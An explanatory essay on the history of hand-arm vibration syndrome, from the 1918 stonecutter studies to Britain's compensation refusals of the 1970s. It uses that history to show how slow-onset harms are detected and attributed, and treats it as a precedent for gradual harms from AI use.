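# Hand-arm vibration syndrome and the detection of slow-onset harms from deployed AI systems

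## What hand-arm vibration syndrome is and why slow harms are hard to see

Hand-arm vibration syndrome (HAVS) is an injury to the blood vessels, nerves and other tissues of the hand and arm caused by working with vibrating tools. Its best-known sign is an attack in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold. This blood-vessel part of the syndrome is called vibration white finger (VWF), and for decades it was the only part that officials counted. Doctors had described the disease by 1918, but Britain did not compensate workers for it until 1985 and had no specific regulation limiting their exposure to vibration until 2005.

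The delay makes the disease a useful precedent for a newer problem. Many people now use AI systems every day, and some of the harms they may suffer would build up gradually, as vibration injury does, with no moment at which anything visibly goes wrong. The long argument over white fingers produced working tools for such harms: agreed case definitions, ways to measure exposure, regular health checks, exposure limits and compensation rules. Whether any of these would work for AI depends on how closely the two kinds of harm resemble each other.

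### Symptoms, mechanism and recovery

Chainsaws, grinders, sanders, hammer drills and jackhammers can cause HAVS, and so can a machine that shakes a piece of metal the worker holds against it. Anyone who uses such tools for more than a few hours a day is at risk, according to DermNet, a reference site on skin disease. *Measurement of muscle passive stiffness in vibration-exposed groundskeepers* (2026) estimates that about 2.5 million workers in the United States are exposed to vibration from power tools. HAVS is the most commonly compensated occupational disorder among Swedish men and makes up more than a third of their compensated cases, according to *Understanding avoidance of medical surveillance for hand-arm vibrations in Sweden* (2026).

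Cold usually sets off an attack. Blood stops reaching the ends of one or more fingers, which go cold and numb and turn white or blue, often with a sharp line where the normal colour begins. As the blood comes back, the fingers turn bright red and tingle. Between attacks the hand can look entirely healthy.

Nerve damage is harder to see and more constant. The worker loses feeling in the fingertips, judges temperature poorly and fumbles with small objects. Grip may weaken too. Of the 31 male patients in *Upper limb disability in Norwegian workers with hand-arm vibration syndrome* (2014), who had used vibrating tools for 23 years on average, 10 had a weak grip, 14 had lost dexterity and 17 were out of work. These men already had established disease, so the figures are weak evidence about the average tool user.

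Researchers can describe the damage better than they can explain it. Gerhardsson, Ahlstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Vibration-induced injuries in workers exposed to transient and high frequency vibrations*, list thickened muscle in the artery walls, damage to the cells lining them, and a shift in chemical signals towards those that narrow blood vessels. Swelling and poor blood supply can also strip nerves of their insulating sheath and then make the fibres waste away. How this damage makes an artery overreact to cold remains largely unknown, according to *Blood biomarkers for occupational hand-arm vibration exposure* (2024). Most specialists regard vibration as the cause and cold as the trigger, though some recent studies leave open the possibility that working in the cold also contributes to the injury.

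Recovery is partial at best once the disease has advanced. Injured vessels recover only to a small extent and injured nerves hardly at all, according to *Vocational rehabilitative decisions after symptoms and findings consistent with hand-arm vibration syndrome* (2024). In *Neurosensory component of hand–arm vibration syndrome*, Aarhus, Veiersted and colleagues (2019) followed up 27 metalworkers 22 years after first diagnosing them. Eighteen had reported numb hands in 1994 and 15 did in 2017, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all but two of the men had kept working with vibration for part of that time, so the study is a poor test of the effect of stopping completely.

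*A follow-up study of vibration-induced injuries* (Gerhardsson, 2024) cites a Danish study that offers better evidence on stopping exposure. Blood pressure in the fingers improved in nearly half of the patients over one to 13 years, most of all in those with little or no recent exposure. Severe cases take longer to recover than mild ones, so a check is far more useful if it catches the injury early.

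Even early symptoms can take years to appear. The time from first exposure to first symptom is called the *latent period*. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Limitations of epidemiology when investigating occupations with a potential for significant vibration exposure* (2023) collects figures from several decades of studies. The Council is the independent body that advises the British government on which work diseases should qualify for benefit. A group of riveters and other pneumatic tool users in the 1930s developed white fingers in under two years, while workers with hand-held grinders in the 1970s took about 18 years.

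Nerve symptoms tend to come first. Nilsson, Wahlström and Burström (2017), in *Hand-arm vibration and the risk of vascular and neurological diseases*, pooled the published studies and estimated that, at a daily dose twice today's British legal limit, a tenth of a group would develop nerve injury after two years and white finger after six. The data points scatter widely around those estimates, so the threefold gap is more trustworthy than either number. Anyone who counts only white fingers is therefore counting the later of the two injuries.

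Symptoms also vary widely among people doing the same work. Some have severe symptoms within a few years, while others go for decades with minor ones. Many cases plateau even though exposure continues. A first attack can even come after exposure has ended, because a worker who stops using the tools in a mild spring may not encounter serious cold until the following winter.

### Why one case is hard to attribute

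Many people's fingers turn white in the cold even though they have never used a vibrating tool. Doctors call the whitening Raynaud's phenomenon, after Maurice Raynaud, who described it in the nineteenth century. The primary form, which has no identifiable cause, usually starts in the teenage years and often runs in families.

A condition's *background rate* is how common it is among people without the exposure in question. For Raynaud's phenomenon, it is roughly 5 per cent on strict criteria. Garner, Kumari and colleagues, in *Prevalence, risk factors and associations of primary Raynaud's phenomenon* (2015), pooled general-population surveys and estimated 4.85 per cent, with a plausible range of about 2 to 9. Looser criteria give 5 to 10 per cent of men and 10 to 20 per cent of women.

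The measured prevalence of white fingers depends heavily on the criteria used. Palmer, Griffin and colleagues (2000), in *Prevalence of Raynaud's phenomenon in Great Britain and its relation to hand transmitted vibration*, posted a questionnaire to 22,194 adults of working age and got 12,907 replies. Of the respondents, 14.2 per cent reported ever having had white fingers. Counting only attacks brought on by cold lowered the figure to 11.8 per cent, and also requiring the white area to have a clear edge lowered it to 4.6 per cent. The largest figure is about three times the smallest, though all three come from the same replies. None is a pure background rate, because some respondents used vibrating tools.

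Attribution means deciding whether a given exposure caused a given harm. If a grinder operator has white fingers and a doctor has only the hand to go on, attribution is close to guesswork. According to the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *A review of the assessment and objective testing of the vascular component* (2019), nobody can distinguish the vibration form from the primary form with certainty by clinical examination. Vibration may whiten mainly the part of the hand that was shaken most, while primary Raynaud's tends to affect both hands alike, but many tools also shake both hands alike. However, if the whitening began before the person first used a vibrating tool, vibration is not the main cause.

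Other illnesses also make it harder to identify the cause of white finger. Bovenzi, Ronchese and colleagues (2025), in *The role of personal risk factors*, combined Italian data on 1,272 men who worked with vibration and 579 who did not. Vibration roughly tripled the odds of white finger. Metabolic disorders such as diabetes did too, though that estimate was much less certain, and the odds also rose with age. A 55-year-old man with diabetes who has used a grinder for twenty years has several plausible causes for his white fingers, and these causes seem to act independently.

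The doctor will probably never see an attack either. Attacks pass quickly, and cooling the hands in a clinic often fails to produce one even in people with established disease, for reasons that are still unclear. Tests of circulation in the fingers give conflicting results. In one study of 139 patients they detected only 23 per cent of cases, while in another, of 60 people, a test of finger blood pressure detected more than 90 per cent. Even a perfect test would only confirm that the fingers whiten, without showing the cause.

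That leaves the patient's own account, sometimes of events years earlier. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council audited 101 recent benefit claims and found that assessors often rejected people because the timing of their symptoms seemed wrong, for example because the symptoms had come on too fast or had stayed the same for years while the work continued. Specialists told the Council that both happen in real cases. The Council recommended new guidance for assessors and encouraged claimants to photograph an attack with their face in the picture. This is sensible, but it also shows how little other evidence there is.

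### What groups of workers show

Studying many workers at once removes much of this uncertainty. The simplest measure is *prevalence*, the share of a group that has a condition at a given time. In an Italian study that the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council cites, 30 per cent of 570 stone workers had white finger. That figure alone could reflect a cold region or a broad definition of the condition, so the researchers also examined a *control group* of similar people who had not been exposed to vibration. They found white finger in 4.3 per cent of this group.

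*Relative risk* is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. Hagberg, Burström and colleagues (2008), in *Incidence of Raynaud's phenomenon in relation to hand-arm vibration exposure*, followed office and manual workers for up to 15 years. For every 1,000 years of working life, 14 men exposed to vibration developed white fingers, compared with 5 unexposed men, a relative risk of 2.8. When the team looked back over earlier years instead, the counts were 16 and 2.4 and the relative risk was near 7, so an exact figure seems hard to establish even within one factory.

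Hand-arm vibration clearly raises the risk of white finger. Nilsson and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.6 across all the studies with a usable comparison. (An odds ratio is similar to a relative risk but is higher when a disease is common.) The odds ratio was 6.9 in the studies least open to bias. If poor research methods had produced the link, we would expect it to be weaker in those studies.

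Group evidence of this strength still does not settle the grinder operator's case. Suppose 5 in 100 unexposed people get white fingers and 10 in 100 exposed people do, giving a relative risk of 2. On the simplest assumption, five of the ten exposed people with the condition would have had it anyway, and we cannot tell from their hands which five. In general, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is (*RR* − 1) / *RR*, where *RR* is the relative risk. That share is half at a relative risk of 2 and two thirds at 3. If nothing else is known about a case, work is the more likely explanation only when the relative risk is above 2. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council therefore looks for a doubling of risk before it treats a disease of this kind as occupational.

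In the survey by Palmer and colleagues, British men exposed to vibration only at work were twice as likely to report cold-induced whitening of the fingers as men who had never been exposed. Among men who had seen a doctor about the problem, the researchers attributed 37.6 per cent of cases to vibration, but no one could have said which cases those were.

Even a simple count of injured workers can be too low, because injured people leave. This is called the *healthy worker effect*, in which the people who remain in a job look healthier than the whole group that the job has exposed. Gerhardsson followed 35 workers at a factory that assembles wheel loaders, a kind of construction vehicle. By 2018, 11 of them had symptoms so bad that they had moved to work without vibration. White finger affected 64 per cent of those 11 and 29 per cent of the 24 who still used vibrating tools. An inspector who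 examined only the people using the tools that day would have reported 29 per cent, but the rate across both groups was 40 per cent. A careless comparison of current users with non-users would even have made vibration seem good for the hands.

### Accidents and slow-onset harms

A *slow-onset harm* builds up through repeated or continued exposure, and no single event marks it. By contrast, if a forestry worker has an accident in which his chainsaw slips and cuts his hand, the injury has a date and a place. His hand was uninjured that morning, so we can tell without a control group that the saw caused the injury.

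Vibration from saws may take eight years to whiten a worker's fingers. His hands may tingle after a shift, but so do many people's, and the tingling goes away. By the first real attack he has perhaps used a dozen saws for three employers, and he is older, which by itself raises the odds of an attack. In those eight years, neither he nor a foreman had anything to record in an accident book. British law treats diseases like this separately from accidents. State industrial injury benefit covers both accidents and "prescribed diseases", which are those on an official list. The government can add a disease to the list only if it is satisfied that the disease is a particular risk of the occupation and that its link to the work can be established or presumed with reasonable certainty in individual cases. For a disease like white finger, somebody must do the research to show this before the disease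 can be listed.

The AI effects at issue, if they are real, would develop slowly. People who hand tasks to an AI system may gradually lose the skill to do them unaided, and people who turn to one for advice or company may come to depend on it. Courts, universities or the press may weaken as more of their work passes through such systems, and in that case there may be no injured person to examine.

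Decades passed between a good medical description of white fingers and a remedy. Did people fail to notice the harm, to prove it or to act on it, and could the same step fail for AI?

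## 1900 to 1960: an early finding that was not followed up

Doctors noticed the harm early and soon had good evidence of its cause. By April 1918 a physician working for the US government had traced white fingers to one tool, about seven years after it came into general use in the trade that complained most. Even the doctor the employers hired agreed that the men's fingers turned white. The investigators disagreed about how much this mattered, and the tool was not changed.

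### The first tools and the first reports

French mines introduced pneumatic tools, which run on compressed air, in 1839, according to the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council. The first medical report that the Council cites came in 1911, when Giovanni Loriga wrote about work with pneumatic hammers in the bulletin of Italy's labour inspectorate. To judge whether the disease was overlooked during those 72 years, we would need to know how many French miners used these tools, and for how many hours a day.

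The dates are more useful for the limestone district around Bedford, Indiana, which then produced the most important building stone in America. Taylor, Wasserman and colleagues (1984), in *Effect of the air hammer on the hands of stonecutters*, write that the air hammer replaced the mallet there around 1900. Leake (1918), in *Health Hazards from the Use of the Air Hammer*, describes a more gradual change, from the first air hammer in Bedford in about 1896 to universal use in about 1911. When federal officials began to ask questions in 1917, the cutters had therefore been doing nearly all their work with the air hammer for about six years.

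The cutter's hammer was small enough to hold like a pen. He held it in his right hand, and a piston inside it struck the end of a steel chisel in his left. The chisel, about ten inches long and often only half an inch thick, was not fastened to the hammer, and he had to press it against the stone at a slant and keep it from turning. His left hand therefore gripped hard and took the blows all day, in a working week of 44 hours.

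### Alice Hamilton's study

The limestone workers reported the condition to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in the spring of 1917. Their union was in dispute with the employers over the air hammer, and someone suggested to the Bureau that the dispute had influenced the complaints. The Bureau sent Alice Hamilton, a physician who specialised in industrial disease. Her report appeared in the April 1918 issue of the Bureau's monthly review. In July the Bureau republished her work in Bulletin 236, *Effect of the Air Hammer on the Hands of Stonecutters* (1918), alongside two reports by other doctors who took a milder view.

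Hamilton's study, which later writers tend to call the Bedford study, also covered sites far from Bedford. Between January and March 1918, choosing days when the temperature was between about −10°C and 1°C, she visited limestone mills in Indiana, granite sheds in Massachusetts and Vermont, marble shops in New York and sandstone mills in Ohio. These visits addressed the suspicion about the union, because granite and marble workers described the same trouble even though their trades had no dispute over the hammer. Many of the granite cutters were Italians who spoke little English. When they understood her question, they held up one, two, three or four fingers of the left hand, and often shook their heads when she pointed to the right hand.

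The first man Hamilton described was a 39-year-old limestone cutter who had worked for 22 years and had no trouble with the older tools. He took up the air hammer nine years before her visit, and in his second winter with it the ring finger of his left hand began to turn white. The little finger followed, then the others, then to a lesser extent the right hand. When she saw him, early on a very cold morning, all four fingers of his left hand were greenish white and shrunken, with a sharp line between the white and the crimson of the rest of the hand. He could no longer tell a dime from a nickel in his pocket by touch.

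The comparison between trades matters more than one man's history, which could be a coincidence. Limestone cutters used the air hammer almost all the time, and marble cutters used it for most of their work. Granite is too hard to shape with it, and most granite cutters used it for four to six hours a day. Limestone and marble cutters complained of more pain and discomfort than granite cutters did. Sandstone cutters barely used the hammer. Hamilton questioned 15 of them, and only three had ever had "dead fingers", as the men called them. All three had cut marble before, and their symptoms were fading.

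The sandstone comparison is also evidence against cold as the main cause, since the sandstone mills were heated about as poorly as the limestone mills. Hamilton's sandstone group was too small to measure the background rate. If 5 per cent of unexposed men have white fingers, a group of 12 has about a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of containing no case. But nearly everyone in the other three trades had the condition, so the difference was still far too large to be due to chance.

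She examined 123 men in those three trades and found only 17 who had never had the condition. She excluded the men who had come to her specially to show their hands, because they would have inflated the rate. Of the remaining 102, whom she had taken as they came, 86 had the condition, a prevalence of 84 per cent.

Later sources give different figures for Hamilton's study. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council lists 36 stonecutters with a prevalence of 89.5 per cent, while Taylor and colleagues give 38 men and 89 per cent. The figure of 38 is more likely to be right, because 34 out of 38 is 89.5 per cent and no whole number out of 36 gives that percentage. These 38 were presumably the limestone cutters of the Bedford area alone. Some accounts give 80 per cent, which is the rate Taylor's team found among 30 cutters when it returned to the district in 1978. Hamilton's own figure of 84 per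 cent is the best one for the stone trades together in 1918.

She named three causes: the long, tight grip on the chisel, the vibration and the cold. The trouble got worse when men used the hammer for too long without a break, gripped too hard, worked in the cold or used a worn hammer. One marble worker told her that he had trouble in any shop that kept old, loose hammers and none with a new small one. She thought the trouble would probably be much reduced if employers and workers could remove these conditions. Some of the changes would have been cheap, such as giving the men a place to warm their hands, but she had not seen one mill, shop or shed where a man could conveniently do so.

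Hamilton did not think the disease was severe. She found no serious secondary effects, and most of the men felt normal between attacks. Some had used the hammer for 15 years or more without numbness. But she also met eight men whose fingers still went white in cold weather four to 12 years after they had given up stonecutting, which was a reason to doubt that the condition would pass once men stopped using the tool.

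### Was it serious?

The other two reports in the bulletin came from the US Public Health Service, which had sent one of its surgeons, J. P. Leake, to Bedford that same winter. Leake called in David Edsall, the Service's consultant in industrial hygiene. To avoid the employers' influence, they asked union officers to bring them the men who complained most, visited many of these men at home and examined nobody an employer had sent.

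The investigators had no doubt that the condition existed. Leake visited six mills on cold mornings and found that 30 of 42 cutters in total had white fingers at the time. He also used the hammer himself for a few minutes one morning. His little finger was cramped and slightly painful all evening, and he noticed this before he remembered the cause.

Leake nonetheless concluded that the condition was "not serious as to life or function", though it was uncomfortable and should be remedied. Edsall, who examined 19 men closely, gave the argument for this view. Symptoms usually appeared within six months to two years of starting to use the hammer, and many of the men had kept using it for years afterwards. Edsall looked for more serious harm in these men and found none, so he thought it unlikely to develop.

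This reasoning was sensible, but the evidence covered too short a time. A few men had used the hammer for 15 years or more, but everyone in the district had been using it for only seven, so Edsall could say little about men who would hold it all day for thirty years. He had also examined each man only once, so he could not see whether anyone was getting worse. Hamilton's first patient said his trouble was still increasing after nine years.

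Edsall and Leake also gave little weight to signs of nerve damage. Edsall found a slight lasting loss of feeling in the fingertips of two of the men he examined and thought it insignificant. He put most other dullness of touch down to callus, which was thick on the men's hands. The union's president had told him that cutters sometimes could not identify coins by feel, so he tested whether all 19 could recognise objects by touch and found that they could do so normally. Leake knew of an earlier report on a granite cutter whose loss of feeling had shown up only in an electrical test, and he reasoned that a loss so hard to detect must be very slight. Nerve injury often comes first, so an early check should look for a faint loss of feeling. Nobody knew this in 1918, and the only way to learn it would have been to examine the same men again some years later.

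Hamilton and Edsall saw similar things but applied different tests. Edsall asked whether the men could still cut stone, and found nobody whose stonework was seriously hampered by the condition. Hamilton also asked how a man would manage if he wanted to do something else. She met one who had tried working in a car repair shop and found that on a cold day he could not pick up small screws with his left hand. Edsall met a former car builder who had returned to his old trade and given it up because his numb fingers could not hold a cold chisel. He also heard of young stonecutters in the army who were having a miserable winter carrying rifles. Yet he called the disorder "possibly of some economic disadvantage to the men", which seems too mild for a skilled man who might one day lose his job in the mill.

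### Was it the vibration?

The doctors also disagreed about the cause. Edsall thought the constant tight grip was the most important factor and wrote that he could neither affirm nor deny a role for vibration. He had two good arguments against vibration as the main cause. Men in other trades used air hammers and felt the vibration just as much, apparently with little or no such effect. He would also have expected vibration to make the whitening spread outwards from where the tool touched the hand, but it began at the fingertips, in the fingers that gripped hardest.

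Leake also favoured grip but would not rule out vibration, partly because he had measured it. He fixed a small copper plate to the chisel and blackened the plate with smoke. While the cutter worked, Leake drew a vibrating tuning fork with a fine point across the plate, scratching a curve. The curve had smooth peaks from the fork and sharp ones from the chisel. Multiplying the fork's frequency by the ratio of sharp peaks to smooth ones gave the chisel's frequency. With a fork of 100 vibrations a second, 12 sharp peaks to every 10 smooth ones would mean 120 blows a second.

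The larger stonecutting hammer struck between 88 and 136 times a second and the smaller one up to 167 times, about two to three times the rate people usually quoted. A riveting hammer struck only about 20 times a second, and a hammer for chipping metal castings about 32. Leake argued that if vibration did harm, it should do the most harm to stonecutters, and stonecutters were the ones with white fingers. This was an early attempt to measure exposure and compare it with disease, but it covered only how fast the tools shook, not how violently.

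Both men relied on the belief that metalworkers were free of the condition. Leake had searched hospital records in Pittsburgh, questioned doctors who treated many metalworkers, and examined several gangs of men at work. He found one case, in a man who had acquired it cutting granite. He wrote that none of the metalworkers who used air hammers "admitted" to white fingers.

Later studies contradicted this belief. When Hunter and colleagues examined British metalworkers in the 1940s, they found white fingers in 62 per cent of riveters and 75 per cent of caulkers, who hammer the seams between metal plates tight. The Pittsburgh men of 1918 may have used their tools less, or may have chosen not to mention their symptoms. Hospital records were a poor source in any case, because the condition seldom sent anyone to hospital.

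Uncertainty about the cause need not have delayed a remedy, since the proposed remedies hardly depended on it. Leake and Edsall suggested a thicker chisel, which would be easier to grip and would shake less because it was heavier. They also suggested an insulating sleeve, heaters near the men, rest periods and a longer hammer that the left hand could hold instead of the chisel. Edsall wanted the men to go back to the mallet for rough shaping, since the hand relaxes slightly after each blow. The employers told him they would welcome this because compressed air was expensive, but that the men refused. The men admitted this and explained that they got more done with the air hammer and that foremen were likely to drop anyone who worked more slowly.

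Edsall thought an ingenious mechanic could probably solve the problem. He wrote that the hammer makers ought to pay for the study, or better still the stone companies, which had the most at stake. That left the decision to businesses that had little immediate reason to fund it, since the men were still cutting stone.

### The employers' doctor and the next thirty years

The stone companies had already hired Francis Barnes, a physician from St Louis, to conduct a study, and he examined limestone workers in December 1917, before Hamilton arrived. Barnes (1919) described the same white fingers, found no sign of the paralysis or insanity that some people had attributed to the hammer, and named cold weather as the major cause. He wrote that the complaints seemed to come less from individual users than from their unions.

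Barnes's explanation does not fit the evidence from either of the other inquiries. Sandstone cutters were just as cold and had no white fingers. Edsall pointed out that stonecutters had been even colder when they used mallets, and such symptoms were apparently unusual and slight then. Yet *Physical Effects of Pneumatic Tools on Limestone Workers* (1920), a two-page government summary for users of the tools, described Barnes's findings as "fairly conclusive", while disclosing that the operators had retained him. His practical advice, much the same as Edsall's, was to warm the chisel, thicken its shank, and stop the men from blocking the hammer's exhaust with a finger, because this blew cold air over the left hand.

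In December 1922, a British member of Parliament asked the Home Secretary whether he knew that riveting and caulking machines were shattering men's nerves, and whether he would add the condition to the schedule of industrial diseases (Hansard, *Industrial diseases pneumatic tools*, 1922). The government replied that its committee had looked into the matter and found no evidence that these tools caused any nervous disease that made men unfit for work. It would investigate further if the member could supply details of actual workmen disabled in this way.

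The member had asked about nerves and the committee had looked for incapacity, so both missed white fingers. Riveters whose fingers turned white every winter morning but who kept working would not have counted as cases, however many there were.

Stonemasons in Auckland, New Zealand, complained about pneumatic drills during a dispute over pay and hours in 1929. The Auckland *Sun* reported the hearing in *Pneumatic Drills* (1929). One mason showed the court his hands. Another, Gilbert Jenkins, said his fingers had become so numb that he could put them into live embers and feel no heat for some minutes. A professor who had tried the machine proposed a sleeve that he thought would cut the jarring by 70 or 80 per cent and might cost about a shilling. On the other side, a master mason said he had seen the machines widely used in Australia and South Africa without complaint, and a retired mason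 said they had never harmed him.

Medical studies continued to appear, and their results agreed closely. The following figures come from the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's table of early research. Fettlers trim the rough edges off metal castings. Dart's subjects worked in aircraft factories.

| Study | Workers | Number examined | Prevalence | Latent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyring 1930 | Fettlers with pneumatic chisels | 90 | 61% | 2 to 10 years |
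| Hunter 1945 | Caulkers | 36 | 75% | 2 to 5 years |
| Hunter 1945 | Fettlers | 108 | 71% | 2 to 5 years |
| Hunter 1945 | Riveters | 78 | 62% | 2 to 5 years |
| Dart 1946 | Users of high-speed rotary tools | 112 | 67% (pain) | Under 2.5 years |
| Agate 1949 | Grinders and polishers | 278 | 66% | 2 years |

Many early studies lacked a control group, and definitions of the disease varied between studies. Dart's figure is for pain, so it should not be averaged with the others. Some researchers may also have chosen workplaces where they had heard complaints. But none of these weaknesses could plausibly explain rates of 60 or 70 per cent in one trade after another, when the background rate was 5 or 10 per cent. Agate's work also persuaded most specialists that vibration was the cause, which settled the argument that Leake and Edsall had left open.

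### Did the disease take too long to appear?

A natural explanation for the slow response is that the disease develops slowly. If symptoms take a decade or two to appear, a whole generation of workers may be injured before anyone suspects the tool. This has happened with some tools, such as the hand-held grinders of the 1970s.

It does not fit the trades that prompted the early reports. Edsall put the usual delay at six months to two years. In a 1954 study by Marshall, 94 per cent of 31 pneumatic hammer users had white fingers, which appeared after three months to two years. Biden-Steele's 1947 study of workers using small electric cutting tools found an average delay of 23 months, though some had symptoms after six. St. Michael's Hospital's *Hand-Arm Vibration Syndrome (HAVS)* (2004) quotes a 1983 bulletin in which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health still warned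 of advanced disease after as little as one year's exposure.

These short delays are partly a result of when the researchers looked. If a tool has been in general use for only seven years, few workers can have used it for 15, so a study will record the quick cases, miss the slow ones, and underestimate the average delay. This cannot explain away the Bedford finding, however. Most of the cutters there already had the disease, so most must have developed it in less time than they had spent using the hammer.

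White fingers were still a slow-onset harm, since a cutter might notice one pale fingertip in his second winter and the whole hand turning pale only by his ninth. But the first symptom appeared soon enough that workers connected it with the tool.

### How workers and employers came to live with it

The reports of 1918 contain a good deal of evidence that the men had come to see white fingers as part of the trade, which may explain why they put up with them even if they knew the cause. Hamilton never had to explain what she was asking about, because everyone recognised dead fingers at once. The men beat their arms across their chests to bring the blood back, put the newspaper down every few minutes while reading, and sometimes slept with the left arm hanging out of bed.

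Several of the men with the most obvious symptoms told Edsall that the condition was fairly minor if this was all it involved, and they usually found "annoying" a strong enough word for it. He compared the feel of the hammer to the noise in many factories, which workers soon stop noticing. Factory noise also does lasting damage to people who have grown used to it, though Edsall did not intend that parallel.

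For about two years the men had been hearing that the hammer might cause paralysis or madness, and numb, white fingers must have seemed minor by comparison. One cutter had died insane, but the cause was syphilis, as his workmates came to accept. Edsall and Barnes both spent much of their effort dispelling these fears, and they were right to do so.

Many workers also blamed the condition on poor technique. Men without symptoms told Hamilton that they held the chisel lightly or wrapped the hand in cotton or wool, though she saw white fingers in many men who wore thick gloves. Older cutters in Bedford said that the young ones gripped too hard. This was probably partly true, since five men told Edsall that their symptoms had almost gone once they learned an easier grip. But it also treated an injury caused by the tool as a lack of skill, so a good craftsman might not want others to know he had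 it.

Money and pride would also have discouraged the cutters from complaining. They were well paid, and many owned excellent homes. A cutter who slowed down to spare his hands risked losing his job, and most of his skill was of little use outside the trade.

Individual workers seem to have coped with the disease while their organisations objected to it. Indiana's limestone workers brought it to the government, and their union fought the employers over the hammer. The Auckland masons took it to court, where Jenkins said he would not work the machine for a pound an hour. Barnes treated this difference as a reason to doubt the complaints, but we would expect it when a harm is mild on any one day, widely shared and risky to complain about alone.

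Employers found the harm easier to accept because they did not suffer it. The Bedford operators and the Auckland employers did not deny that the men's fingers turned white. The Bedford operators said they favoured more use of the mallet, but their foremen favoured speed. The Auckland employers treated the absence of complaints elsewhere as evidence that the machines were safe.

### How a disease can seem to disappear

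In 1960 Pecora and colleagues surveyed the disease in the United States and concluded that it might be nearly extinct there. They were wrong, but a careful person could easily have reached the same conclusion.

The healthy worker effect is one way a survey can understate harm. In an invented factory, 100 men use the same tool and 50 of them have white fingers, a prevalence of 50 per cent. Over a few years, 30 of the injured men leave because of their hands, and 10 healthy men leave for ordinary reasons. Of the 60 men who remain, 20 are injured. A doctor who examines all of them will find a prevalence of 33 per cent, although nobody has recovered and the tool is just as harmful as before.

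In general, if *p* is the original prevalence, *a* the share of injured men who leave and *b* the share of healthy men who leave, the prevalence among those who stay is

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

If half the men are injured (*p* = 0.5), and 60% of the injured men (*a* = 0.6) and 20% of the healthy men (*b* = 0.2) leave, then 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, of the remaining men are injured. The measured rate is lower than the true rate whenever injured men are more likely to leave than healthy ones.

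Hiring makes the error worse. Suppose the factory replaces the 40 men who left with 40 healthy newcomers. The doctor now finds 20 injured men out of 100. Three surveys of this factory would give 50, 33 and 20 per cent, so the disease would seem to be dying out, even though 50 of the 140 men who have worked there, or 36 per cent, are injured and the newcomers have not yet had time to develop the disease.

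The effect was probably small among the Bedford stonecutters. Edsall found that skilled cutters usually stayed in the trade, and he heard of only two or three who had left because of their hands. Leake traced three men who had supposedly quit because of the hammer. One had quarrelled with his foreman, one had wanted easier and steadier work, and the third had been frightened by a doctor's prediction. The effect would be larger in a job that was easier to leave, such as unskilled foundry work.

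There is no evidence that this bias misled Pecora's team. A simpler problem is that a national assessment can miss existing cases if it relies on doctors' or employers' records. Leake's search in Pittsburgh had already shown how little such records might contain. A man who thinks his white fingers are normal does not see a doctor about them. If he does see one, the doctor has no accident to record and, because the man has no benefit to claim, little reason to ask about his tools.

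Later evidence leaves little doubt that the disease had persisted. *Raynaud's phenomenon of occupational origin* (1990) cites a US Public Health Service estimate, made about twenty years after Pecora's survey, that 1.2 million American workers were at risk from exposure. If only a tenth of those exposed had white fingers, there were 120,000 cases. Chain saws, recently introduced in forestry, were causing new cases. In 1978, Taylor and colleagues examined cutters in Indiana who were using air hammers of the same design as those of 1918, and found that four in five had white fingers.

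## 1960 to 1985: the demand for individual proof and the delay in compensation

By 1960 few specialists in Britain doubted that vibrating tools caused white fingers. The dispute was now about compensation, because no doctor could prove that work had caused a particular claimant's white fingers. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council declined to recommend state benefit for the disease in 1954, 1970 and 1975. It recommended benefit in 1981, and workers could claim from April 1985.

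### Accident or gradual process

One British worker had won compensation in 1946. He had trimmed castings with an electric rotating tool at the Ford Motor Company, and he claimed under a law that compensated injuries by accident. The Court of Appeal treated each blow of the tool against his hands as an accident, and his white fingers as the cumulative injury. In 1949 a tribunal rejected a similar claim because it held that the claimant's incapacity came from a continuous process rather than an accident.

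William Taylor, a physician in Dundee who led much of the British research on the disease, describes both cases in his 1977 thesis, *Raynaud's phenomenon of occupational origin*. The tribunal's description was more accurate, since no single blow from a grinder injures anybody. But under that description, workers could get state benefit only if the government added white finger to its list of prescribed diseases. In 1950 the minister asked the Council whether to add it.

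A majority of the Council said no in 1954 because it was hard to tell occupational cases from natural ones, define which jobs should qualify, and diagnose the condition or assess how far it disabled anyone. Most cases also seemed trivial, and the majority thought that most sufferers would fall below the 1 per cent disablement the scheme required for payment.

Five of the 17 members wanted to list the disease. L. G. Norman, the medical officer of London Transport, disagreed with both sides and wanted to list it but pay only people whose disablement exceeded 10 per cent. This was a severe test, because the loss of a ring finger counted as 7 per cent.

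Taylor admired Norman's proposal and thought the majority's reasoning was weak. He was right that many trivial cases are no reason to refuse the few serious ones. The 1 per cent minimum would have excluded trivial claims anyway, though doctors would still have had to examine every applicant.

### The refusals of 1970 and 1975

The minister asked again in 1967, this time about damage to bones, joints, muscles and nerves as well as blood vessels. To inform the Council, Alice Stewart surveyed more than 1,000 users of vibrating tools in 27 occupations.

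By the interim report of 1970, the majority had come to think that a reliable work history, including the tools a claimant had used, would separate occupational cases from natural ones. According to the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's 2023 history, the report also raised the idea of a minimum dose of vibration. If the scheme paid only people who had used a tool for long enough, it would compensate fewer natural cases. The majority still refused, because no generally recognised clinical test could show how disabled a claimant was.

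The 1975 report reached the same conclusion, again by a majority. The Council accepted that vibrating tools had affected the fingers of several thousand people, and that a few of them had to change jobs and lost substantial earnings. But it regarded the condition in general as a temporary inconvenience and urged industry to reduce exposure instead.

According to the minister's summary of the decision in Hansard, the record of Parliament, the Council had found no objective test that would reliably identify occupational white finger in a particular person and allow a reasonably accurate assessment of the disablement. It did not expect anyone to devise one. Attributing the condition to work was again an obstacle, five years after the majority had thought a work history would deal with it.

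### How strong were the Council's reasons?

The Council had a serious argument. The law allowed the government to list a disease only if officials could attribute particular cases to the work with reasonable certainty. If 100,000 people used vibrating tools and 5 per cent of them would have had white fingers anyway, 5,000 people would have a genuine condition that their work did not cause, and many of them would sincerely blame the tool. A medical board would have had little evidence beyond the account of a claimant who stood to gain from it.

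Disablement was just as hard to judge. One man's fingers might turn white for five minutes on frosty mornings and another's for an hour at a time all year round, but both men's hands could look healthy when the board examined them.

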